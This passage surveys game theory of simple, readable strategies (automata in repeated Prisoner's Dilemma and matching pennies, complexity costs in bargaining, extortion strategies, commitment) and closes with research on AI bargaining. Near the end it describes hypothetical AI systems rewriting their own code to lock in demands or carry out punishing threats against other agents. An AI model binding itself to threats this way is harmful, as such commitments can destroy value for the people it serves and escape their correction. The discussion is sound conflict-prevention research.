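A reused state serves two purposes, so it must accept either move from the opponent without punishing it. An opponent who knew which states were reused could exploit this, but the opponent doesn't know, and a wrong guess sends the machine back to the long punishment at the start. To get through these punishments and keep guessing, the opponent would need a machine with many extra states. If the penalty for extra states is high enough, the search isn't worthwhile. Without a penalty, a player could build a machine large enough to find the reused states.

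The machines in this equilibrium are large. For the six-round cycle, the conditions in the proof require about 25 million states per machine. The equilibrium also depends on secrecy, because a player who could read the opponent's machine would see which states it reuses. The result is therefore little help to players who want others to read their strategies.

### A cap instead of a cost

A cap on the number of states does not penalize players for using states within it, so they have no reason to delete a threat. With a cap of two states, two grim triggers are again in equilibrium. Only a cap of one state would force the players to give up the threat.

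A cap on strategy size can make cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Without a cap, players defect throughout in every equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A cap can change this because a player has to count the rounds to defect at exactly the right moment, and a small strategy may be unable to count that far.

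Rubinstein illustrates this with a simpler game. In each round, both players choose whether to continue or stop. If both continue, each gets 3 and play goes on. If only one stops, it gets 5, the other gets 0, and the game ends. If both stop, each gets 1 and the game also ends. Without any limit on strategies, both stop in the first round.

Suppose there are 101 rounds. A machine that always continues needs one state. Against another such machine, the only way to do better is to stop in round 101, which earns 2 more but takes 101 states. With a cap of 100 states nobody can do this, so both players continuing to the end is an equilibrium. Deducting at least 0.02 from a player's payoff for each state has the same effect, because the 100 extra states would lose the player at least 2. Stopping at once remains an equilibrium in both cases. In this game, a deduction for states discourages players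 from counting rounds in order to cheat, whereas in the endless Prisoner's Dilemma it removes the threat that deters cheating.

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) proved that near-full cooperation can be an equilibrium even when the machines can have far more states than the game has rounds. According to Neyman's survey, for any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and each machine's cap on states is between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, there is an equilibrium whose payoffs are within 1/*k* of full cooperation. With *k* = 10, for example, a cap can be as high as the tenth power of the number of rounds.

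Such machines have enough states to count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to use those states for something else. At the start, each machine sends a randomly chosen message, coded as a series of cooperations and defections. If the opponent doesn't repeat the message correctly, the machine defects for the rest of the game. Each machine needs most of its states to handle every message it could receive.

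Rubinstein's version lets the machines send messages directly. Suppose the cap is a million states and there are almost a million possible messages. A machine needs about 100 extra states to count 101 rounds after one particular message, so it can no longer answer about 100 other messages. A machine that cheats this way gains 2 if the opponent sends that particular message, which happens about once in a million games. It fails to answer about 100 times as often, and each time it loses nearly everything it could have earned.

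This stops working if the caps grow exponentially with the number of rounds at a fast enough rate, because the machines can then carry out every strategy and only defection remains. Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extended the result for smaller caps to other two-player games, provided at least one of the caps isn't too large. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) found that an automaton and a perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, can also cooperate in almost every round if their complexity is limited.

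Rubinstein doubts that any of this explains why people cooperate. He finds it artificial for players to use their actions as a code, and he thinks people would still cooperate even in a short game they had plenty of time to analyse. In his view, reasoning backwards from the last round is a standard tool in mathematics but not part of how people normally think.

### Simple strategies in bargaining

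In many bargaining models, the players take turns proposing how to split a prize. If the other player accepts, the game ends; if not, that player makes the next proposal. Each round of delay makes the prize worth less. A player can threaten to refuse an offer. Some of these threats depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so a machine needs extra states to carry them out.

Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson (1998), in *Evolutionary stability in alternating-offers bargaining games*, looked for strategies that no other strategy can displace from a population, assuming that the simpler of two equally successful strategies has the advantage. Players who use such a strategy agree at once, and neither would gain by waiting a round to get the other's share. If there are 10 units and each round of delay takes away 10% of their value, each player's share *x* must satisfy *x* ≥ 0.9(10 − *x*), so each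 gets between 4.74 and 5.26 units. Binmore and colleagues obtained this result with a weaker notion of complexity than the number of states.

A preference for simplicity doesn't always lead to an even split. *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* (Chatterjee and Sabourian, 2000) studies bargaining among *n* players who must all agree, with complexity as a tie-breaker. Every split that was possible without complexity costs remains possible, but the paper shows that agreement must come by round *n*.

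Unequal splits survive because a stubborn strategy can be very simple. In the two-player case, player 1 can always demand 9 and refuse anything less, while player 2 always offers 9 and accepts 1. Neither player has to remember earlier rounds, so neither strategy can be made simpler. When Chatterjee and Sabourian added noise to the game, only one split survived, and it is nearly equal when delay reduces the payoffs only slightly.

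Lee and Sabourian studied two other kinds of bargaining. In one, the players interact in some other way after each refusal, as when a union decides whether to strike against a firm. In the other, each player must pay a small fee for every round in which it wants to bargain. Lee and Sabourian required threats to be credible, meaning a player would want to carry them out if the occasion arose. The table includes Chatterjee and Sabourian's result for comparison.

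| Setting | Without complexity costs | With complexity costs |
|---|---|---|
| **All *n* players must agree** | Any split, possibly after a long delay | Any split, by round *n* |
| **Two players also interact after each refusal** | Many outcomes, including delay and permanent disagreement | Very little waste in the long run if the players are patient; any agreement comes by round 2 |
| **Two players pay a fee to bargain** | Immediate, delayed or no agreement | No agreement |

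Without a fee, complexity costs prevent long delays because a late agreement always leaves a state that one player could remove. Suppose two players would agree in round 5. If the proposer had already made the same offer in an earlier round, its machine could reuse the earlier state in round 5. If the offer was new, the responder could delete its state for round 5 and let an earlier state accept that offer. The proposer never makes that offer in the earlier round, so nothing else changes. In both cases a player gets the same payoff with fewer states, so the original machines were not in equilibrium.

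In *Complexity and Competition*, Gale and Sabourian (2005) found a similar effect in markets where buyers and sellers meet and bargain in pairs. Such markets usually have many equilibria in which people don't trade on competitive terms. But if traders are even slightly averse to complexity, they follow simple rules and reach the competitive outcome.

Any fee, however small, reverses the effect of simplicity. Suppose both players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. The proposer has no reason to offer the responder more than waiting for the next round is worth. The responder can get that much by staying away, which also saves the fee, so it doesn't turn up. This is true in every round, so the players never bargain at all. They could avoid this if the responder threatened to answer a low offer with punishment in later rounds, because the proposer would then have to offer enough to cover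 the fee. But the responder's machine would need a state for this punishment. The players would never use that state while they kept to the agreement, so the responder would do better to delete it.

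## Can a more powerful opponent exploit a simple player?

A penalty on extra states gives both players a reason to keep their machines small. But a simple negotiator may also meet an opponent who has no such reason, remembers every round and can compute without limit. In a game of pure conflict, this opponent eventually wins everything there is to win. If the players have something to share, however, the simple player can gain far more than its opponent.

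### Games of pure conflict

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 2 wins 1 unit from player 1, and if they differ, player 1 wins 1 unit from player 2. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose two players repeat a zero-sum game forever. Player 1 uses a finite automaton that makes no random choices, and player 2 can use any strategy. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, proved that player 2 can always push the automaton's long-run average payoff down to its security level, the most that player 1 could guarantee with a single fixed action. In matching pennies this level is −1, so the automaton loses almost every round.

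Player 2 can learn to beat the automaton without seeing its diagram. It lists all automata in order of size and assumes that it faces the first one. It works out which coin that automaton would show next and shows the same. Whenever it loses a round, it moves to the next automaton on the list that fits all the moves so far. The real automaton has some finite place on the list, so player 2 loses only a finite number of rounds.

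Exploiting a simple player takes a lot of memory. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many states player 2 would need if it also had to use an automaton. In this model, each player can choose its automaton at random, without the opponent seeing the choice. If player 1 has *n* states, player 2's advantage shrinks to nothing as *n* grows, unless player 2's number of states grows at least exponentially in *n*. Even *n*¹⁰⁰ states are not enough.

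Suppose player 1 flips a coin 100 times, stores the results in a machine with 100 states, and has the machine repeat them in order, whatever the opponent does. Player 2's machine has 10,000 states and begins each repetition in one of them. From any given starting state, each guess has an even chance of being right, and the chance of at least 75 right guesses out of 100 is about 1 in 3.5 million. The chance that starting in any of the 10,000 states would produce that many right guesses is therefore below 0.3%.

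The defence works only if player 2 can't see the stored sequence. If player 2 could read the diagram, a machine with 100 states would be enough to match every move. A readable automaton that makes no random choices therefore has no protection in a game of pure conflict. Flipping a new coin in each round does protect a program, because an opponent can't predict the flips by reading it.

With enough states, player 2 can win even against a hidden machine. Ben-Porath's construction goes through all the machines player 1 could be using, much like the unlimited player with its list. For matching pennies, it needs *n*^(2*n*+2) × 2^*n* states to beat every machine with *n* states, which is about 10²⁵ when *n* is 10. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, reduced this to 2^*n* times a polynomial in *n*. Player 2 doesn't intend to let player 1's machine win a round, so it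 can ignore what that machine would do after a win, which reduces the number of states needed.

Makarov also proved that about 2^*n* states are necessary. Player 1's machine could be a ring of *n* states that moves to the next state whenever it loses. To win every round from some point on, player 2 needs a separate loop of at least *n* states for each pattern of heads and tails the ring could contain. For *n* = 10 there are 99 such patterns, not counting rotations and patterns that repeat a shorter one, so player 2 needs at least 990 states. For *n* = 20, player 2 needs more than a million.

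Choosing a good automaton is difficult too. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, showed that no fast method finds the best reply to an opponent who chooses among automata at random, unless the number of automata the opponent might use is known in advance.

A similar result holds for players who remember only recent rounds. According to *Growth of Strategy Sets*, a player whose memory at round *t* covers some constant times log *t* rounds can guarantee the same average payoff as an unlimited one, even against an opponent who remembers everything. This memory only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

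### The tyranny of the weak

In a zero-sum game, the strong player's best reply is also the worst one for the automaton. This is not true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the automaton's owner can take advantage of that.

In a paper subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", Gilboa and Samet considered automata in which every state can lead to every other state. Against these, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever automaton it faces. It experiments until it has learned how the automaton works, then plays a best response. But the automaton's owner can predict this and choose one against which the best response favours the owner, which Gilboa and Samet describe as blackmail.

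Suppose an automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats a five-round cycle, defecting three times and then cooperating twice. If the opponent always cooperates, the automaton's owner gets 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.6. The opponent gets 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, an average of 1.2. This is a poor deal for the opponent, but better than the 1 per round that each player would get from mutual defection.

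The automaton needs a threat, because an opponent who always defected against this cycle would average 2.2. Suppose that after any defection, the machine defects for *k* rounds and then starts the cycle again. The opponent does best to cheat in the last round of the cycle, after it has already collected 3 in the fourth. It then gets 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 in the cycle and 1 in each round of punishment, so its average is

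(7 + *k*)/(5 + *k*).

This is below 1.2 if *k* is greater than 5. With six rounds of punishment, the opponent would average 13/11, or about 1.18. Cheating earlier in the cycle earns at most 1 per round on average. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating in every round, including the three in which it gets nothing.

This machine has 11 states, but six are enough. After a defection, the smaller machine defects until the opponent has cooperated once, and then restarts the cycle. This punishment needs only one extra state. An opponent who cheats in the last round now gets 7 over six rounds, an average of about 1.17.

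The order of the rounds also matters. If the machine cooperated in the first two rounds of the cycle instead of the last two, an opponent could collect payoffs of 3 and 4 right away and accept the punishment. Deterring cheating would then require 24 rounds of punishment.

The owner's demands are limited because the opponent needs to average more than 1 per round. An opponent who cooperates throughout gets 3 whenever the machine cooperates and 0 otherwise, so the machine must cooperate in more than a third of the rounds. This keeps the owner's average below 3.67.

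An opponent that can read the diagram immediately learns that it can get at most 1.2, so making the machine readable only speeds up the blackmail. The owner gains an advantage by committing to a fixed rule, much as a bargainer can by making a fixed demand. A powerful player could submit the same six-state machine, so the advantage doesn't depend on being weak.

### Machines that don't forgive

Gilboa and Samet need every state to lead to every other because otherwise an experiment can permanently lower the opponent's payoff. An opponent who has seen only cooperation can't tell whether it faces CooperateBot or the grim trigger. If it defects once to find out, it can get 4 per round from CooperateBot, but it will never again get more than 1 per round from the grim trigger. If it never defects, it gets 3 per round from either, so no strategy is best against both.

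Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call machines like the grim trigger vengeful. They give the stronger player a grace period to learn, then compare it only with strategies that made the same moves during that period. By this standard, one computable strategy does as well as possible against every finite automaton. For example, once the stronger player has set off the grim trigger, the best it can do is defect in every later round. But the standard does not count the payoff lost because of moves made during the grace period, which against the grim trigger is 2 units in every later round.

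### A password

Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects until the opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, which works like a password. It then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates, the automaton goes back to waiting for the password. An opponent who knows the password can score 4 in nearly every round.

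A machine with *n* states can store a password of *n* − 1 moves, and there are 2^(*n*−1) such passwords. The machine always defects until the opponent plays the right one, so the opponent gets no clues and makes the same moves during the search whatever the password is. The opponent's first 2^(*n*−1) moves contain fewer than 2^(*n*−1) sequences of the right length, so they miss at least one password. With 21 states, there is a password the opponent won't have found after 1,048,576 rounds.

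The search is slow, and it also lowers the opponent's payoff. The opponent gets nothing whenever it cooperates, so if it cooperates about half the time, it averages 0.5, compared with 1 from constant defection.

In matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that learns to beat any automaton with *n* states in a number of rounds that grows as a power of *n*. It plays a fixed test sequence and uses the replies to identify the machine's current state. Whenever two states give the same replies but later behave differently, it lengthens the test to tell them apart. A machine with 21 states has 210 pairs, so the strategy lengthens the test at most 210 times.

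The difference arises because the machine can reward or punish its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in matching pennies. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows the machine's next move can win 1 whether that move is heads or tails, and the opponent learns something from every round it loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to cooperation earns 4 and the best reply to defection only 1, so the machine can withhold the higher payoff until the opponent does exactly the right thing.

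An opponent who can read the machine's code can see the 20-move password in the diagram. In this case the owner may prefer to keep the code secret, since it gets 0 whenever its machine cooperates with a defector. A more sensible owner would have the machine respond to the password with ordinary mutual cooperation. The password would then be a handshake, and players who knew it would get 3 while strangers got 1.

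### When no program can find the best response

Reading the code helps against the password machine because the best response to it is easy to work out from the diagram. For some more powerful strategies, this is impossible. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed a computable strategy that has a best response, but none that is computable. Fortnow and Whang strengthened the result with a strategy that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical program, and showed that no computable reply to it comes close to the best one.

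The strategy works by punishing predictability:

1. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before. Each phase tests one program from a list of all programs, using one earlier round and one number of steps *k*. Over the whole game, every combination of program, test round and number of steps has its turn.
2. In each phase, the strategy gives the program the history up to the test round. If the program takes exactly *k* steps to output the move that the opponent actually made next, the strategy defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates for the whole phase.
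3. Suppose the opponent's moves come from some program. That program is on the list and always predicts the opponent correctly, so for every test round, one phase has the right number of steps. The strategy therefore defects for a whole phase again and again, without end.
4. A phase is about as long as all the earlier ones together. The opponent gets at most 1 per round during a phase of defection and at most 4 before it, so its average by the end of the phase is at most about 2.5.

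Every computable opponent keeps falling back to an average of 2.5 or less. An opponent could escape this by doing the opposite of what the relevant program would do in each test round and defecting in all other rounds, but it would have to know whether each program on the list ever produces a move, which means solving the halting problem. The strategy would always cooperate with such an opponent, and because test rounds become extremely rare, the opponent's average would approach 4.

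The strategy itself doesn't have this difficulty because, like SleeperBot, it runs each program for a fixed number of steps. Its code is short, and an opponent who reads all of it can predict its next move but can't work out the best plan for the whole game. A player's expressive power can therefore keep an opponent from finding the best response, even if the opponent has as much computing power and can see the code.

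This need not benefit the strategy's owner, who would get 0 in almost every round if the opponent could play the best response. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, raise the same concern about Knoblauch's strategy, which may keep other programs from getting the maximum payoff only by lowering its own. They show how to build similar tests into the strategies of the folk theorems, so that the result can be an equilibrium. But the other player's strategy in such an equilibrium must be uncomputable, so no program could play it.

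Dargaj and Simonsen also determined which games have this problem. It arises whenever the most a player can earn exceeds its threat point, calculated without random choices. These two figures are 4 and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 10 and 0 in the demand game. In matching pennies both are 1, so the problem does not arise. A player who can work out the opponent's next move in that game only has to match it, and doesn't need to plan further ahead. Consistent with this, Fortnow and Whang found a computable strategy for matching pennies that eventually beats every polynomial-time opponent.

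If a simple player makes random choices, its opponent may have no best response, even in matching pennies. Fortnow and Whang give a small automaton that flips coins. Its opponent should show tails at first, then switch permanently to heads. If the opponent waits *k* rounds before switching, its expected average payoff is 1 − 2^(−*k*). Waiting one more round is always better, but an opponent that never switches gets −1.

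### Extortion with a memory of one round

The six-state blackmailer has to keep track of its cycle, but a player that can make random choices can enforce an unfair split while remembering only the last round, as Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They discovered a family of rules that do this, now known as zero-determinant strategies after the algebra behind them.

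One example for the Prisoner's Dilemma can be checked without that algebra. Suppose a program cooperates with a probability of 40% if the opponent cooperated in the last round, and defects if the opponent defected. If the opponent cooperates in a share *c* of all rounds, the program cooperates in a share 0.4*c*. Each player gets 1 when it defects and another 3 when the other cooperates, so the long-run averages are

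- for the opponent, (1 − *c*) + 3 × 0.4*c* = 1 + 0.2*c*
- for the program's owner, (1 − 0.4*c*) + 3*c* = 1 + 2.6*c*.

The owner's gain over mutual defection is always 13 times the opponent's. The opponent can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, so it does best by always cooperating. The opponent then averages 1.2 and the owner 3.6, the same as with the six-state blackmailer.

These formulas depend only on *c*, not on the opponent's memory or computing power. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains why this is true in general. A player who remembers only one round can't react to patterns that span several, so any opponent, however complex, looks to that player like one who also remembers only one round.

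Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the opponent's payoff. If a program cooperates with probability 2/3 after the opponent cooperates and 1/3 after it defects, the opponent averages 2 whatever it does. The owner's average can be anything from 0.67 to 3.33, depending on how often the opponent cooperates.

The table compares several programs that cooperate in the first round and never cooperate after a defection. The 100% version is tit-for-tat.

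| Chance of cooperating after cooperation | Opponent's best response | Owner then earns | Opponent then earns | Each earns against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **60%** | always cooperate | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| **40%** | always cooperate | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| **30%** | always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the main weakness of extortion. When two extortioners meet, each sometimes fails to return the other's cooperation, and neither cooperates again once both have defected, so both end up defecting. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows how scoring poorly against its own copies can eliminate a strategy from a population. In its example, a lone defector gets 5, and one strategy holds every opponent to an average of 2. Against Pavlov, which repeats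 its last move if it did well and changes it otherwise, this strategy averages 2.45 to Pavlov's 2. But it holds its own copies to 2, while two Pavlovs get 3 each, so Pavlov drives the strategy to extinction even if the strategy starts with 90% of the population.

A strategy that could recognise its own copies and cooperate with them would avoid this. In Adami and Hintze's example, such a strategy can take over a population of DefectBots if it starts as more than 20% of the population. But they expect the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals could evolve to imitate the signal the copies use.

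A longer memory also helps with recognition. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that extra memory doesn't change what a player can get from a given opponent with a memory of one round, but may change what it gets against its own copies. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found fairly simple strategies with longer memories that avoid lasting defection among themselves, which extortioners with a memory of one round can't do.

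Extortion also fails against an opponent who doesn't adapt. If the 40% extortioner meets tit-for-tat, the first failure to cooperate leads to a defection in return, and soon both defect for good. The extortioner's owner gets 1, when it could have had 3 by playing fair. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified several classes of "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner who wants to maximise its payoff eventually has to offer a fair split. Either player can therefore end up conceding, depending on which one adjusts to the other.

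People often resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), volunteers played against either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners earned more than each person they played against, but less than the generous partners did. The volunteers refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, which reduced their own payoffs and the extortioners' payoffs even more.

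Making the strategy visible can help an extortioner. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, some players could see the probability that their partner would cooperate, while others saw only what the partner did. Extortioners who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when the probability was visible. The paper compares this to an ultimatum, because choosing a visible probability amounts to offering a particular split.

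### Every small machine against every other

Someone designed each of these strategies to make a point. Wolfram's *Games between Programs* (June 2026) reports the results of running all possible small machines against each other. There are 22 automata with up to two states and 956 with up to three, counting machines that behave identically as one.

In matching pennies, extra states helped a lot. The best two-state machine averaged 0.151 per round against all 22 two-state machines, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the best three-state machine averaged 0.593 against the same opponents. The best four-state machine won almost every round against 16 of the 22. Wolfram made random changes to a ten-state machine, kept those that did no harm, and arrived at one that eventually wins every round against all 22. Ben-Porath's general construction would have used 256 states for this. The ten-state machine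 settles into different groups of states against different opponents, so in effect it has a separate routine for each kind of opponent.

Extra states helped much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best average against two-state machines was −0.87 for a two-state machine, −0.80 for three states, −0.77 for four and −0.73 for the best ten-state machine Wolfram found. (All the averages are negative because of the payoffs Wolfram used.)

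The best two-state machine was the grim trigger, though it took the lead only after 13 rounds. Tit-for-tat was well down the ranking. One reason is that the field includes every machine, however poor, and some alternate between cooperating and defecting whatever the opponent does. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the grim trigger would average 2.5 against such a machine and tit-for-tat only 2, because tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move just as the opponent switches to the other one. A field of programs that people chose to submit would contain fewer such opponents, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the grim trigger would do there.

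Wolfram found no strong link between how well three-state machines played matching pennies and how complicated their behaviour was. Strategies based on cellular automata started with the opponent's entire history of moves as a row of cells, then repeatedly updated the row by a fixed rule. The most successful of these rules tended to behave simply.

Simple strategies like these can be hard to analyse when they play each other. Two finite automata always end up in a cycle, but Wolfram's cellular automata may not, because they use an ever-growing history. Rules 6 and 7, two of the 16 simplest, each behave in an orderly way when run alone. When they played matching pennies against each other, their moves showed no sign of repeating, and after 500 rounds it was still unclear which would win.

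## Does being rigid and predictable help in bargaining?

A bargainer may benefit from being predictable, because an opponent who knows that a demand will never change can only accept it or get nothing. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player does best when nobody can predict its moves. The economist Thomas Schelling built *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) around the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who has given up the freedom to accept a worse offer can't be pressured into accepting it. Schelling's later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, describes how he had the idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

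### Always demanding 9

NineBot is a program for the demand game that ignores its input and always demands 9 of the 10 units. FollowBot runs the opponent's program to determine what it will demand, then demands whatever is left. Against NineBot, FollowBot demands 1, because 1 is better than nothing, and NineBot gets 9.

Two NineBots demand 18 units between them and get nothing. NineBot also gets nothing from FiveBot, which always demands 5 and so refuses any split that gives it less than half.

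NineBot therefore succeeds only if its opponent sees NineBot's demand before choosing its own, believes that the demand won't change, and prefers 1 unit to nothing. Suppose a share *q* of opponents are FollowBots and the rest are FiveBots. NineBot averages 9*q*, while FiveBot gets 5 against every opponent. Demanding 9 does better than demanding 5 only if more than 5/9 of opponents are FollowBots.

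A one-line program's commitment is easy to believe because anyone can see that the program has no instruction to back down. Complex systems have a much harder time making believable commitments. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects that advanced AI systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be readable could first have changed something in its surroundings that affects the deal, and checking for this would take a lot of effort. Leskelä also notes that the ability to make believable commitments helps agents keep agreements but also makes their threats more effective.

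### Refusing a bad split

FollowBot does badly because it makes the best possible reply to every demand it meets, which rewards other players for making high demands. Anyone who expects to face it should submit NineBot, or even demand all 10 units, since FollowBot would then ask for 0.

FiveBot gives up the 1 unit it could get from NineBot, but players who read FiveBot before choosing a program do best to demand 5. Suppose a share *p* of opponents are fixed NineBots, and the rest choose a program after reading their opponent's. FiveBot then averages 5(1 − *p*), while FollowBot gets at most 1. Refusing NineBot's demand is the better policy unless more than 80% of opponents are fixed NineBots.

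A player can refuse unfair demands only some of the time. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) discusses a popular proposal called the Fair Policy, under which a player makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. In the demand game, a player could give way to a demand *d* above 5 with probability 4.5/*d*. The opponent then averages 4.5 however much it demands, which is less than the 5 it would get by being fair. Against a demand of 9, the player gives way half the time and averages 0.5, instead of the 0 it would get by always refusing.

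DiGiovanni objects that refusal deters only opponents who choose their demands in response to it. The refuser's own demand doesn't depend on what the opponent has chosen, because otherwise the opponent could exploit it. The opponent may have committed itself for the same reason. NineBot's owner can also expect others to see the commitment to 9 and adjust to it, just as FiveBot's owner expects others to adjust to FiveBot's commitment. The Fair Policy would solve this problem if nearly every capable agent adopted it with the same idea of fairness, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this.

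### Pretending to be stubborn

If players can't read each other's programs, a flexible bargainer can pretend to be rigid. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analyse what happens when both sides do this. Two players divide a prize that loses value while they argue. Each player has a small probability *z* of being a stubborn type, who always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible player starts by choosing a stubborn type to imitate, and can then hold out or give in to the opponent's demand. Any other offer would show that it is flexible. Levin (2006), in notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, explains that this is essentially the same as giving in.

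Suppose the prize is 10 units, both players demand 6, and each day of delay costs 1% of the value of any agreement. A player who gives in gets 4. By waiting another day it loses 0.04, but it gains 2 if the opponent gives in that day. The two choices are equally good if the opponent gives in with a probability of 2% per day, because 2% of 2 is 0.04. In equilibrium, both players give in at this rate. For demands *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ, the rate at which player *i* gives in is

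λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(10 − *d*ᵢ)/(*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ − 10),

where *r*ⱼ is the rate at which delay reduces the prize's value for player *j*.

Stubborn players never give in, so each day without a deal makes it more likely that the opponent is one of them. If *z* is 1%, every flexible player has given in after about 230 days. The two sides fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which happens once in 10,000 cases, but the delay leaves them with much less to share. A flexible player averages 4, exactly what it would have got by giving in on the first day, and the players together lose more than 2 of the 10 units. If both imitate a demand of 9, each averages 1 and they lose more than 8.

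The result changes if one player is more patient. Suppose each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 2% for player 2 and still only 1% for player 1. By the formula, player 1 must give in at 4% per day and player 2 at 2%. After 115 days, all flexible players in player 1's position would have given in, but many in player 2's position would still be holding out. Abreu and Gul prove that both sides must finish giving in at the same moment, which requires player 2 to give in at the very start with 90% probability. If *z* is 0.01% instead of 1%, this probability rises to 99%.

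As stubborn types become rarer, the weaker side gives in immediately almost every time, and the delay disappears. If there are stubborn types for a wide enough range of demands, player 1's share approaches

*r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂),

which in this example is 2/3 of the prize, or 6.67 units. If player 1 demands that much, any demand by player 2 for more than the remaining 3.33 makes player 2 the side that has to give in. Delay can persist in special cases, for example when two equally patient players can only imitate types who demand well over half.

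In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in the laboratory by adding stubborn types to the game. The results broadly fitted the theory, and participants imitated those types.

A readable program can't bluff in this way, because its code shows whether it will ever give in. Abreu and Gul build on an earlier result by Roger Myerson for the case where only one side is known to be flexible. If offers are frequent, that side accepts the other's demand almost at once, however unlikely the other side is to be stubborn. A flexible program is in this weak position if its opponent can read its code but it can't read the opponent's. Its owner would do better to show the opponent a rigid program.

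### The race to commit

If the first player to show its demand has the advantage, each player wants to fix its demand before learning the other's. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

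The order in which agents learn about each other matters more than clock time. An agent that cares only about consequences adjusts to any commitment it already knows about, so it gains by committing before it learns more. But at that point it has also done the least thinking. Kokotajlo argues that agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, while each benefits individually from committing earlier.

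The danger remains even when both sides have good intentions. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other counts demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

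These rules can easily give different splits. Suppose two players divide 10 units, but player 2 has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution is an even split, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product of their shares. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, player 1 gets 6.67 and player 2 gets 3.33, each two thirds of its maximum. If each player commits to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 11.67, more than the 10 available, though both think they are being fair.

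The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has, and in the demand game both would then get nothing.

Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if it turned out to be incompatible with the other's. But according to the agenda, the other system could exploit this promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to make their demands unconditional.

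Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that software, unlike people, can bind itself by changing its code, and that AI systems may care less about their reputations. Another objection is that an AI persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also be persuaded by many other silly arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it, and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

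### Why an agent might refuse to look

Two 2026 forum posts by Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center's agenda, explain why an agent might choose not to find out what the other side will demand, even though that is the obvious way to avoid a clash. The first, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, assumes that agents can make fully believable commitments and have no private information. Before they bargain, they decide what to commit to and what to learn about each other. An agent can block information about the other's commitments to show that those commitments can't influence it.

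In the second post, *Taboo "equilibrium"* (July 2026), Bob can look up Alice's program on a server before submitting his own. If Alice's program can detect this, she has a reason to make it demand more from an opponent who looked, since such an opponent probably intends to adjust to it. Suppose Bob expects it to demand 8 if he looks, which would leave him with a certain 2. If he demands 5 without looking, he gets 5 if Alice's program leaves him that much and nothing otherwise. Unless he especially dislikes risk, he should refuse to look if he thinks his chance of getting the 5 is above 40%.

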